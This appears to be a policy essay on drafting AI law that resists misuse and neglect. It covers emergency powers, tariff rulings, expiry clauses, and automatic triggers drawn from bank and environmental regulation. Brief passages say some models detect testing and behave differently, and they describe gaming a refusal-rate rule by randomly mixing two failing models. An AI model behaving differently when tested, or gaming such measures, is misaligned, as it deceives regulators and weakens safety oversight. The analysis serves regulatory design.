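The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists each declaration and its outcome. Of the first 33, issued between 1979 and September 2001, presidents had revoked 22 by June 2026 and were still renewing nine. Several of the revocations only moved the controls into a newer emergency. One declaration, from April 1980, has apparently never been renewed or terminated. Only one expired, in 2013, and the president had declared a replacement covering the same property a year earlier. Almost all the emergencies that ended did so because a president chose to end them, not because the annual expiry date passed.

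Even a missed renewal had little effect. An emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months because Barack Obama had renewed it early, in January 2017, and his successor did not issue a renewal notice until March 2018. The list still shows the emergency as in force.

The vague ground matters more now that presidents use it more. An analysis in The Spokesman-Review found that presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and early 2025, and that Trump declared as many in the first month of his second term. Diamond, who works for an environmental law centre, adds that in one year Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders outside IEEPA as any predecessor had in a whole presidency. That count is rough because it comes from searching orders for the word "emergency".

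Diamond's main example is the National Energy Emergency, which Trump declared on his first day back in office, saying the country produced too little energy. Agencies used it to stop coal plants from retiring and to shorten environmental reviews, while the administration was trying to block wind power. Officials could have argued that the country was short of power available at any hour, which wind can't guarantee. But they didn't have to, because courts often treat the declaration of an emergency as a political question outside their reach. In January 2026 Trump renewed the emergency for a year without further explanation.

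### Tariffs under three statutes

In February 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illicit drugs and used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another over trade deficits and put tariffs of at least 10 per cent on imports from almost every trading partner. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the 48 years since Congress passed it.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA authorises no tariffs. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) sets out the reasoning. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" imports, but the government could not identify any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The word appears in a list with eight other verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", none of which involves raising money. The Court inferred that Congress would have mentioned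 tariffs if it had meant to allow them. The judges enforced the list of permitted actions and did not rule on whether a trade deficit that had lasted for decades was an "unusual and extraordinary threat".

That day Trump turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 for a 10 per cent tariff on most imports. In May the Court of International Trade ruled against this one too. According to NAM's *Court Rules Against Section 122 Tariffs, Order Halted*, two of its judges found that the administration's analysis did not fit what Congress in 1974 had understood "balance-of-payments deficits" to mean. The government had helped the challengers in the earlier litigation by telling an appeals court that Section 122 had no obvious application to trade deficits, which are "conceptually distinct" from balance-of-payments deficits.

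The ruling had little practical effect because the appeals court paused it on 12 May, as Gibson Dunn's *Section 122 Global Tariffs Invalidated by the Court of International Trade* reports. The tariffs ended when they expired on 24 July, while the appeal was still pending. Section 122 limits tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them, and Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, judged an extension unlikely so close to the midterm elections.

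New tariffs began the same day under Section 301 of the same Act. They were 10 or 12.5 per cent and covered 60 economies that supply nearly all US imports, according to *Trump Administration Implements Replacement Tariffs Covering Most U.S. Imports* (Townsend, Lo and colleagues, 2026).

| Statute | Ground | Highest rate | Time limit | How the tariffs fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Unusual and extraordinary foreign threat | None stated | One year, renewable by the president | In force for about a year, until the Supreme Court struck them down |
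| Section 122 | Large and serious balance-of-payments deficits, or certain other payments problems | 15% | 150 days, extendable only by Congress | Expired on schedule despite a pending appeal |
| Section 301 | Unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory foreign trade practices | No fixed cap | Four years, longer if an industry that benefits asks | Replaced the Section 122 tariffs the day they ended |

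The limits had some effect, even though importers were paying a similar tax at the end of the sequence. Each defeat pushed the administration towards a statute with more conditions. Section 301 requires a finding about each country's conduct, which gives importers of that country's goods something specific to contest. The rates in July were also lower than many of the tariffs of 2025. But because there was no exclusive-means clause, the president kept most of the policy after losing the power he had first used for it.

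Drafters can learn the most from comparing the two expiry rules. The emergencies law lets the president extend an emergency past its expiry date by giving notice, and dozens of emergencies have accumulated. Under Section 122, an extension needs a vote that the president doesn't control, and the measure ended on day 150.

Courts were slower, because the lower courts ruled against the IEEPA tariffs in 2025 but left them in force during the appeals. Monthly revenue from all import taxes peaked at more than $31 billion that October. Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ* reports that in November 2026 the government was still contesting an order to refund every importer who had paid. A refund can repair much of the harm from an unlawful tax, but it is harder to compensate a hospital for a month without software it relied on.

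### Who settles an ambiguous term

Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous term in a statute if it was reasonable, even if they would have read the term differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they may give weight to an agency's experience.

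Suppose the director of the AI Safety Office announces that "grave risk to public safety" includes political misinformation. Under *Chevron*, a judge who thought this reading poor but tolerable would have had to accept it, and the next director could have adopted a different one. Now the judge decides what the phrase means, and that decision binds later directors too. The change also restrains a director who wants to regulate less and reads "frontier model" so narrowly that no model qualifies. The drawback is that faithful directors can no longer expect deference when they adapt an old word to a new technology.

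Congress can still give an agency the last word, within limits, by writing that a term has the meaning the agency sets by regulation, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". Drafters therefore have to decide for each term whether they trust future judges or future officials more. *Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of statutes, and judges still defer to an agency's technical findings, so a hostile director may find it easier to misstate a test result than to misread a definition.

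The tariff judgment left open whether the "major questions" doctrine applies to foreign affairs statutes. Under that doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues used it against the tariffs, three other justices in the majority thought it unnecessary, and the three dissenters would not have applied it to a foreign affairs statute. A company fighting an AI restriction based on export law therefore can't count on the doctrine. Drafters should state expressly whether officials have a shutdown power.

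The best reason for care at the outset is Justice Gorsuch's warning that, without a demand for clear wording, powers that Congress delegates "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve".

### Expiry of powers and of duties

The expiry date in Section 122 worked well because it ended a contested measure before the courts could. But expiry dates also end laws that protect people, so opponents can get rid of those laws just by waiting.

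The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required high-risk chemical plants to guard against theft and attack. The programme expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote, and the Senate did not act in time. The government lost its authority to inspect the plants or enforce their security plans.

Export controls had a similar problem for decades. The Export Administration Act of 1979 kept expiring, and presidents declared emergencies to continue the controls without it. The Brennan Center lists six such declarations between 1983 and 2001. The controls survived because each president wanted them to, and a hostile president could have ended them by not declaring an emergency. This history also shows that letting an ordinary power expire can encourage presidents to use emergency powers.

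Expiry suits some provisions, but it can make a protective duty much easier to end. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have an independent 30 per cent chance of being hostile to such a duty. Leaving aside veto overrides, a permanent duty is repealed only if all three are hostile, which has a 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, chance of happening. An expiring duty ends if any one of them refuses to renew it, which has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, chance. In practice, one party often controls all three, which narrows the gap. If they always agreed, both chances would be 30 per cent.

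The same arithmetic supports expiry when a president is misusing a power. The president won't sign a repeal, so a permanent power lasts unless two-thirds of each house vote to end it. An expiring power ends if either house declines to renew it. If each house has an independent 30 per cent chance of declining, the chance that the power ends is 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent.

### Letting powers lapse while duties persist

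One proposal that follows almost directly from these numbers is that coercive powers should lapse unless the legislature renews them, while duties should have no end date. In the invented Act, the power to suspend models might expire every five years, but companies would still have to report escapes and the Office would still have to investigate them.

The proposal is a sound starting point, but powers and duties are harder to separate than they appear. A company's duty to report depends on a fine for not reporting. If the fine lapses because it counts as a coercive power, the duty becomes unenforceable, so the penalties for breaking a duty have to last as long as the duty does. A duty to hand over data also gives the government a power to demand it, which a hostile director could use to burden a disfavoured company. Permanent reporting duties therefore need permanent limits on how officials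 use the data.

A more serious difficulty with expiry is that a shutdown power is itself a protection, so letting it expire reduces the risk of misuse but increases the risk of neglect. A legislature friendly to AI companies could let the power lapse in a quiet year, and the next official to face an escaped model would have to either do nothing or misuse some other statute.

It may be better to put the short deadlines on individual orders and give the power itself no expiry date. Each suspension could end after 30 days unless the director makes a new finding on evidence gathered since the previous one, and after 150 days unless Congress extends it. A misused order would then end fairly soon, and opponents couldn't remove the power by waiting for it to expire. The Act would also have to forbid a new order on the same facts, or a hostile director could replace each expired order with an identical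 one. A drafter who still wants the power to expire could set a long period, such as ten years, and guarantee a vote on renewal so that a single senator can't block the vote.

### The case against creating the power

All of these techniques assume that the government should have a power to restrict AI models. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Lyons (2026) opposes requiring government approval before a model is released. He argues that regulators can measure a drug's risks because its chemical properties are fixed, but a language model can behave unpredictably across an almost unlimited range of uses. If developers can't eliminate failures in their own models, a government certificate would give false security. He adds that the cost of compliance would protect large companies from start-ups. He prefers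 self-policing backed by lawsuits, and notes that Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026 without a law requiring it.

The point about start-ups is good, and applies even if every official is faithful. Self-policing is a less convincing answer to bad implementers, because it makes the company the implementer. Anthropic's managers held Mythos back, but their successors or competitors might not. Lawsuits deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, and they come after the harm. Lyons's objections apply more strongly to a licence for every model than to a power to suspend one after an accident.

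Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, suggested in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (July 2026) that the administration's approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI", meaning a licensing agency like the one for drugs. The comparison, from a think tank that distrusts licensing, implies that unwritten powers can be worse than written ones. Londoño's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (October 2026) argued that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, that this endangers protected expression, and that limiting the government is as urgent as limiting the companies.

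A drafter can accept that argument and still create a new power. If officials already have broad export and emergency powers, refusing to pass an AI law leaves those powers as they are. A narrow shutdown power could reduce what the government can do to an AI company, but only if it comes with an exclusive-means clause. Without that clause, it would only add to the government's powers, and the sceptics would be right to oppose the bill.

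The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a similar conclusion from a prediction about politics. In Marginal Revolution's *A simple model of AI governance*, he writes that he trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts the government, whichever party is in power. But he expects a government with no say to "lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants lasting forms of interference that do some good for safety and give officials some control, and a feeling of control, without giving them too much. The export controls of June 2026, three months after his post, fit the prediction fairly well, although officials used a licence requirement and did not take the company over. Cowen doesn't say how much control is enough in his post, which is only a few sentences long. Officials who get a little control may also use it to demand more.

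### Building capacity before regulating

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", a strategy of avoiding heavy regulation for now while governments build the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution is a real possibility within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that it will eventually need some government oversight, and that the necessary institutions take years to build. They therefore argue that governments should spend almost without limit on expertise and information, because even a 5 per cent chance that a measure helps would justify its cost.

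Their list includes reports to government, public disclosure, audits, whistleblower protection and model testing. Most of these place little burden on companies. They estimate that the abandoned Biden reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

This plan has advantages when the successor is unknown. Knowledge is harder to use against a company than a shutdown order, and expertise may survive a change of government, as the AI Safety Institute's did. In a shorter article for AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) concedes the main objection, that building capacity may look like giving the government a hammer and promising that it won't start "hallucinating nails". He can't promise that nobody will abuse the new authorities.

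Winter and Bullock's safeguards don't quite meet that objection. They suggest narrowing what Congress delegates and keeping agencies responsive to oversight by Congress and the White House, but White House oversight doesn't help if the White House is the hostile party. Waiting also risks having the shutdown power written in a panic. They warn that an unprepared government may regulate clumsily once the danger is plain, and panicked legislators are unlikely to spend long on expiry dates and burdens of proof. That is a reason to pass a tightly limited emergency power before a crisis, alongside the capacity they recommend.

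### Precise wording that ages

Winter and Bullock also object to writing precise definitions into statute, because they become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, changing its figure would have required new legislation. Thresholds based on computation become outdated in the same way. Winter and Bullock therefore recommend leaving the definition of "frontier model" to an agency that can update it.

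The drafters of SB 1047 probably chose a fixed threshold of $100 million to reassure small companies that the law would never reach them. Earlier versions had a more flexible definition, which a hostile agency could use to raise the threshold until the law covered nobody, or to lower it to bring a critic under the law.

Drafters can avoid much of this conflict by making the wording that describes the technology easy to revise and the wording that restrains the official hard to revise. A figure for training cost can be out of date within months, but a 30-day limit, a duty to publish reasons or a ban on politically motivated orders does not depend on how anyone trains a model.

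Even the revisable terms can have limits. The Act could let the Office change its computation threshold by regulation, but by no more than a factor of ten in either direction without a vote in Congress. It could also require the same threshold for every company, so that a director who wanted to target a company for criticizing the Office would have to regulate that company's competitors too.

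## Automatic triggers and default outcomes

Limits on a shutdown power restrain a director who overuses it, but not one who ignores accident reports. Drafters can address neglect with automatic triggers, which are clauses that impose a legal consequence when a specified fact is measured or a date passes, without anyone having to decide. The default outcome is what the law makes happen if the implementer does nothing.

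### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a fictional Model Safety Act says that if a model completes more than half the tasks in a standard hacking test, its developer must restrict it to vetted customers within 48 hours. An accredited laboratory runs the test. The director of the AI Safety Office may lift the restriction by publishing reasons, and may change the test or the 50% threshold by regulation.

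A hostile director who wants to leave developers alone can't ignore the result, but can choose an easier test, accredit a laboratory that depends on developers for business, raise the threshold to 90 per cent, or lift each restriction with a paragraph of boilerplate. The trigger moves discretion from the decision to the measurement, which helps only if the measurement is harder to corrupt than the decision or easier for outsiders to check.

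A trigger can require a decision rather than a specific action. The Act could instead give the director ten days after a high score to decide whether to restrict the model, and require the director to publish reasons either way. This weaker form suits a measure that is often wrong, because an official can disregard a false alarm. It would get a careless director's attention, but a hostile one could publish reasons and do nothing.

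### Capital ratios for banks

American bank regulation contains one of the best-documented triggers. A bank's capital, roughly what it owns minus what it owes, is the amount it can lose before depositors' money is at risk. In the 1980s regulators had wide discretion over weak banks and tended to use it gently. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that regulators preferred to deal with banks informally. In about half of 72 sampled cases of banks struggling to meet capital standards, informal action neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying causes.

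Later that year Congress passed a law requiring "prompt corrective action", under which regulators must sort banks into five categories by their capital and treat each lower category more severely. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) lists the categories as they stood after the financial crisis. In the table, risk-weighted assets count a risky loan for more than a safe bond, and core capital (officially "Tier 1") is mostly shareholders' equity.

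| Category | Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, % of all assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10 or more | 6 or more | 5 or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 or more | 4 or more | 4 or more |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8 | Under 4 | Under 4 |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6 | Under 3 | Under 3 |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of all assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

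A bank must pass all three tests to stay in the top two categories. An undercapitalised bank has to produce a plan to restore its capital. Regulators generally have to close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days. If they find that a bank is operating unsafely, they may also move it down a category early, after notice and a chance for a hearing.

These rules performed poorly in the financial crisis, their first serious test. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the lower three categories. Of these, 270 failed, each at a cost to the deposit insurance fund. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 per cent at 25 banks that failed without first hitting a trigger. After GAO allowed for the banks' financial condition, the triggers were associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically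 significant.

The main fault was using capital as the measure, because capital falls late. Borrowers stop paying before a bank records the loss. At the end of 2007, bad loans were 3.2 per cent of assets at the banks that later failed and 1.0 per cent at comparable healthy ones. Nearly half of the failures came within two quarters of the bank becoming undercapitalised. A joint review by several inspectors general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) found that regulators had applied the rules appropriately but that relying on capital had limited the rules' effect.

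Regulators put more than four-fifths of 252 failed banks on a watch list in the two years before they failed, a median of 631 days ahead. In many cases they then took no enforcement action, or acted only in the final days before the trigger or the failure. The law allowed regulators to act early but required them to act only at a late stage, and they met that requirement much more reliably than they used their discretion.

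These figures probably understate the benefits of the triggers. A comparison of failed banks leaves out banks that raised capital to stay clear of a trigger, and officials said banks often hold extra capital for that reason. Regulators also said that the rules helped state officials close banks despite political pressure to spare them, and that 90 days' warning brought higher bids from buyers. The triggers seem to have been better at stopping officials from indulging banks than at preventing losses.

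### Bans that took effect unless the agency acted

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was notoriously late in carrying out a 1976 law on hazardous waste. In *State of Ill. v. Gorsuch* (1981), a federal judge refused to give it two more years to write rules for burying such waste, after it had missed each of its earlier deadlines. Congress also investigated the agency extensively during President Reagan's first three years, according to *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, an article by a lawyer in an EPA regional office.

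In 1984 Congress gave EPA 76 new deadlines and attached "hammers" to eight of them, which were rules written by Congress that would take effect if the agency missed the date. The most important hammers banned companies from putting untreated hazardous waste in the ground unless EPA had set treatment standards by the deadline. Congress copied some of the limits from California's regulations, such as 500 milligrams of lead per litre, to avoid years of litigation over the numbers.

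By April 1988, according to GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988), EPA had met three of the four hammer deadlines that had come due, but only 24 of 62 ordinary ones, or 39 per cent. Four deadlines are very few to judge by, and if EPA had chosen at random which 27 of the 66 deadlines to meet, it would have met at least three of the four hammers about 18 per cent of the time. But it almost met the fourth, which concerned requests to exempt particular wastes, by deciding 147 of 150 requests in time. The penalty for the three late decisions fell on the applicants, who lost their temporary exemptions, rather than on EPA.

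A later comparison is more persuasive because the same agency had the same kind of task in both cases. EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Certain "California List" Hazardous Wastes* (1987) explains that most wastes already listed in 1984 faced an automatic ban if EPA had no standards by 8 May 1990. For wastes listed later, EPA had six months to decide, but missing the deadline had no automatic consequence. EPA published the last of the standards for the older wastes on 1 June 1990, within weeks of the deadline. It missed the six-month deadlines, and the Environmental Defense Fund sued, according to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. However, six months is also much less time than the five and a half years EPA had for the older wastes.

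The hammers probably worked because industry disliked the default. Without standards, companies would have had nowhere to bury their waste, so they had reason to press EPA to finish. An administration that wanted to help them couldn't do it by delaying, as it could under an ordinary deadline. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986), a court found that review by the White House budget office had held up EPA rules past a deadline that had no hammer, and ruled that such reviews must end in time for EPA to meet its deadlines.

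An agency will generally write a rule if it prefers that rule to the default by enough to justify the effort. An agency that likes the default will do nothing. A default ban therefore gives officials who want less regulation a reason to act, but a hostile official who wants a ban can get one by missing the deadline.

Sylvester (2024), in *Compelling Compliance*, adds that Congress needs a default bad enough to make the agency act but not so bad that Congress would oppose it. Congress also has to agree on the details of the default, often on a subject it understands less well than the agency does. A law on food labels avoided this difficulty by making the Food and Drug Administration's own proposed rules final if it missed its deadline, though an agency in a hurry might propose poor ones. The waste law also let EPA postpone a ban if the country lacked treatment capacity, and EPA proposed a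 two-year delay for some wastes because there were too few incinerators.

Deadlines also draw staff away from work without deadlines. About 2,500 waste sites might have needed cleaning up, but Congress had set no deadline for this, and GAO reported that the cleanup could take until 2025. A drafter who attaches a trigger to one duty should expect a stretched agency to neglect the others.

### The board that never met

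The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to slow the growth of spending in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Medicare's chief actuary had to project each year how fast spending per person would grow (U.S. Code, *Independent Payment Advisory Board*, 2011). If projected growth exceeded a target, the Board had to propose savings. For the early years, the target was the average of general and medical inflation (Congressional Research Service, *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)*).

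The drafters guarded well against neglect. If the Board proposed nothing, the health secretary had to make a proposal instead, and the savings would take effect unless Congress passed a law to stop or replace them. Presidents left the Board empty, but this could not disable the scheme. The law firm Alston & Bird (2017) noted that nobody had been nominated in seven years.

The trigger never fired before Congress repealed the Board in February 2018. *FAQs*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, says that the actuary found growth below the target every year from 2013 and did not expect it to exceed the target until 2021, which would have meant savings in 2023. AJMC's *Goodbye IPAB* (2018) reports almost universal opposition from the health sector. The anaesthetists' society ASA (2018) welcomed the repeal and complained that the cuts would have fallen disproportionately on doctors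 because hospitals were exempt until 2020.

The Board is therefore good evidence of how such a clause can lose support, though not of whether its trigger would have worked. Doctors knew they would lose money, while the taxpayers who stood to gain would have seen no benefit for years. By contrast, the waste hammers gave industry a reason to want the agency's rules, and a bank that hits a capital trigger is usually too weak to have much influence in Congress. A trigger in an AI law might last longer if it also gave developers something they valued, such as clear permission to release a model that passes its tests.

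### The European Union's computation threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

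The presumption falls between a trigger that forces action and one that only forces a decision. A model above the computation threshold is subject to the duties by default, but its developer may argue that it is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. If the Commission does nothing, the duties apply to models above the threshold and not to those below it, which is a sensible default if computation is a good indicator of danger.

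Training computation is a practical measure because developers know it before training ends and can't make it look smaller by changing how the model behaves. But it measures the effort put into a model rather than the danger the model poses, and developers calculate it themselves. Because the threshold counts only training, a developer could also stop just below it and then improve the model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question.

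The Commission can change the threshold through a "delegated act", a kind of secondary law. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three, and the new threshold takes effect if neither objects. If a Commission friendly to developers raised the threshold to 10^27, opponents would need a majority of all members of the Parliament, or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, to stop it. A drafter more worried about neglect could require both bodies to approve an increase, so that the old threshold would stay in place if they did nothing.

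### Changes that officials approve in advance

A trigger tied to a model's release leaves open what happens when the developer updates the model a month later. The Food and Drug Administration has faced this problem with medical devices that contain AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes the agency's solution, the Predetermined Change Control Plan, in which the manufacturer sets out the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Once the agency has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

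An AI law could do the same. Under the invented Act, a developer could retrain an approved model as often as it liked, but an update that raised the model's score on the hacking test by more than five points would need a new review. A slow or vindictive director could not hold up routine updates. But a director who favours a company could approve a very loose plan, which the next director would inherit.

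The medical evidence has little bearing on frontier models. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 devices with AI, but 76 per cent were for radiology, most did one narrow task, and none used generative AI. A manufacturer can specify what retraining should change in a tumour detector, but this is much harder for a model that writes code and gives legal advice.

### Safety buffers modelled on bank capital

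*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes a scheme based on Basel III, the international bank standards that followed the 2008 crisis. The scheme covers models that companies use internally, before any release. It would require more testing and tighter controls for riskier models, just as riskier banks must hold more capital. Three numbers set the requirement for a model m.

Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

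ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m)

C is training computation, A is autonomy and R is reach. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours measures how much experts have attacked the model to find its faults:

CRTH(m) = Σ hᵢ × ιᵢ × αᵢ

Each evaluator's hours h count for less if the evaluator is less independent (ι) or has less access to the model (α). The Alignment Robustness Score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

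Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its autonomy is about 0.70 and its reach about 0.15, and multiplying the three figures gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed little about the agent's tools, so the regulator uses the upper estimates, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the ECAR to 6.4 × 10^25, above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10^25. That tier requires 1,000 hours of evaluation. Evaluators spent 1,680 hours on the model, but these count as only 588 because the company's own staff did most of the work. The robustness score is 0.62, below the required 0.75. The company must therefore cut the agent's access to other systems, stop expanding its use and pay for an independent evaluation.

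Penalizing secrecy is a good idea because the regulator doesn't have to prove what the company is hiding, but the details are easier to attack. Autonomy is scored relative to the industry's most autonomous system, so if a competitor built one twice as autonomous, this agent's upper estimate would fall from 0.85 to 0.425. Its ECAR would drop to 3.2 × 10^25 and it would leave the strictest tier, even though the agent itself hadn't changed. The company could also make up for the missing testing with about 1,370 more hours of testing by its own staff, whose hours have a weight of 0.3. Mehta calls the weights placeholders and suggests discounting repetitive tests, which would help.

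The scheme includes a Capability Surge Index, which would track how fast the industry's models were advancing, much as bank regulators track credit relative to national income. When the index rose, the regulator would have to respond publicly and explain its decision, but would keep the final say over requirements. The paper's term for this is "guided discretion". If a model crossed a danger threshold that the regulator had declared beforehand, however, controls could tighten at once, without waiting for the slower measures.

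Unusually for such a proposal, the paper treats the regulator as a threat. It warns that officials could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, demand back doors or punish firms that had fallen out of favour. A hostile government could also inherit a voluntary reporting system and make it mandatory "without structural change". The suggested protections include collecting less data, penalising its use for other purposes, review by judges and expiry unless the legislature renews the scheme. The warning applies to the agency the paper suggests should receive the reports, the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose export powers had been used to take Anthropic's models offline only weeks earlier.

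Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks also has limits. Auditors cannot check a model's capability the way they check a bank's balance sheet. There is also no equivalent of a central bank's loan to a failing bank once a dangerous model has spread. Precise ratios might therefore create false confidence.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Several AI companies have policies that tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Each company writes the thresholds, runs the tests, applies the consequences and can change any of them, so it is both drafter and implementer.

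Anthropic's first such policy, in September 2023, included commitments to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced those commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports, according to Mehta. By 26 May the policy had reached version 3.3. The change shows that a company's own trigger does little to bind its later managers, who can remove the consequence before the threshold is met. A company can have respectable reasons to drop a promise to pause, such as the worry that less careful competitors would carry on.

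One of Anthropic's remaining thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI progress, and it applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models.

Counting expected progress avoids the delay that weakened the bank triggers. But it also makes the trigger depend on a forecast, so managers who wanted to avoid the consequence could forecast slower progress. Anthropic did the opposite, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the filing was part of a plan to sell shares to the public, and investors may regard rapid progress as good news. A better test of the policy would be whether the company admits reaching a threshold when doing so would cost it money.

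### Measures that companies can game

Any trigger gives someone a reason to influence the measure it depends on, which is another case of Goodhart's law. When banks calculated their own risks, they chose assumptions that made those risks look smaller. The Basel rules now stop a bank's own method from bringing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the figure from a standard method. AI adds a further difficulty because some recent models detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

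In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove that a regulator who sees only a model's outputs can keep out every provider that breaks a rule while admitting every provider that follows it if and only if the set of failing output patterns is closed and convex. "Closed" means the set includes its own boundary, and "convex" means any random mixture of failing models also fails.

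Many reasonable rules don't satisfy this condition. Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse more than 70 per cent of hacking requests and more than 70 per cent of bioweapon requests. Model A refuses 95 per cent of the hacking requests and 60 per cent of the bioweapon requests, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. A company that sends each request to A or B at random refuses 77.5 per cent of both kinds. It passes without improving either model, and an attacker can keep resending a request until the model that is laxer on that kind of request answers.

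The regulator could reject every service that a mixture of failing models could imitate, but this would also exclude honest companies. A model that refuses all hacking requests and exactly 70 per cent of bioweapon requests fails the rule, as does one with those rates reversed. An even mixture of the two refuses 85 per cent of each kind. The regulator would therefore have to reject an honest model that refuses 84 per cent of each kind, although the stated standard is 70.

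Singh and colleagues suggest using a weighted average instead of requiring a minimum in each category. Mixing models that fail this test can't produce one that passes, because the mixture's average lies between those of its parts. But under a rule requiring an average above 70 per cent, models A and B would each pass on their own, with 77.5. A drafter who cares about the weakest category has to tolerate some gaming, reject some good models or find another way to stop mixing, such as testing each underlying model separately. Separate testing requires more access than the theorem assumes, which is a good reason to write that access into the law.

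The theorem also assumes that providers want profit and will stay out of a market where they expect to lose money. It doesn't cover a company that cheats in other ways, or an official who picks the test.

### False alarms and deliberate ones

Dangerous models are probably rare among those that officials test, so even a good test will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose officials test 200 models a year, two of which are dangerous, and the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. On average it flags 1.8 dangerous models and 9.9 safe ones, so only about 15 per cent of alarms are genuine. Under the previous section's burden-of-proof formula, automatic suspension would be worthwhile only if leaving a dangerous model running were more than 5.5 times as harmful as a needless suspension.

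If a model must also fail a second, independent test, the alarms fall to 1.6 dangerous models and 0.5 safe ones a year, and about 77 per cent are genuine. But the number of dangerous models that escape detection roughly doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4 a year. A drafter could let the first failure trigger a milder measure, such as closer monitoring, and reserve suspension for the second.

Someone may also set off an alarm on purpose. A competitor could send in a false report of an escape, or a hostile official could keep ordering tests until the model failed one. If a safe model has a 5 per cent chance of failing each test, and the tests are independent, it has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one of twenty. The law can prevent this kind of repeated testing by fixing the tests in advance and counting every result. It can also require the laboratory to publish its method, so that others can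 repeat the test. A drafter can't do much about a report that is false but plausible, except to keep the first consequence mild and punish people who lie.

### Which default is safer if nobody acts

The choice of default matters most with a careless implementer, who will often let the default take effect. If a routine release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious danger, the burden-of-proof formula implies that stopping it is better only if a missed danger would be more than 999 times as harmful as a needless stop. After a confirmed escape, the probability of serious danger might be 30 per cent, which would lower that threshold to about 2.3 times. The same person can therefore favour letting models run by default before an incident and restricting them by default after one.

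If a release needs approval and silence counts as refusal, a director who is hostile to a company can ban its models by never answering. If silence counts as approval, a director who dislikes regulation can let every model through in the same way. Neither default is safe against both directors, so it helps if someone else can act when the director doesn't. For example, American whistleblower law lets an employee go to court if the Labor Department hasn't decided a complaint within 180 days.

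In the invented Act, a confirmed escape could automatically restrict the model to existing customers with essential uses, such as hospitals. The restriction would end when the director published a finding that the developer had fixed the fault, or when two accredited laboratories certified the fix. A director therefore couldn't lift the restriction to help the company, or prolong it to harm the company, just by waiting. If the country had too few laboratories, the Act would need a safety valve like the one for incinerators.

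The case for ending suspensions after 30 days unless the director renews them applies to orders that an official chooses to issue, because the main danger there is misuse and a short expiry date limits it. A restriction triggered by a fact that outsiders have confirmed should last until somebody shows that the fact has changed. Otherwise, a neglectful director could release a dangerous model by doing nothing.

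## Review rights against action and inaction

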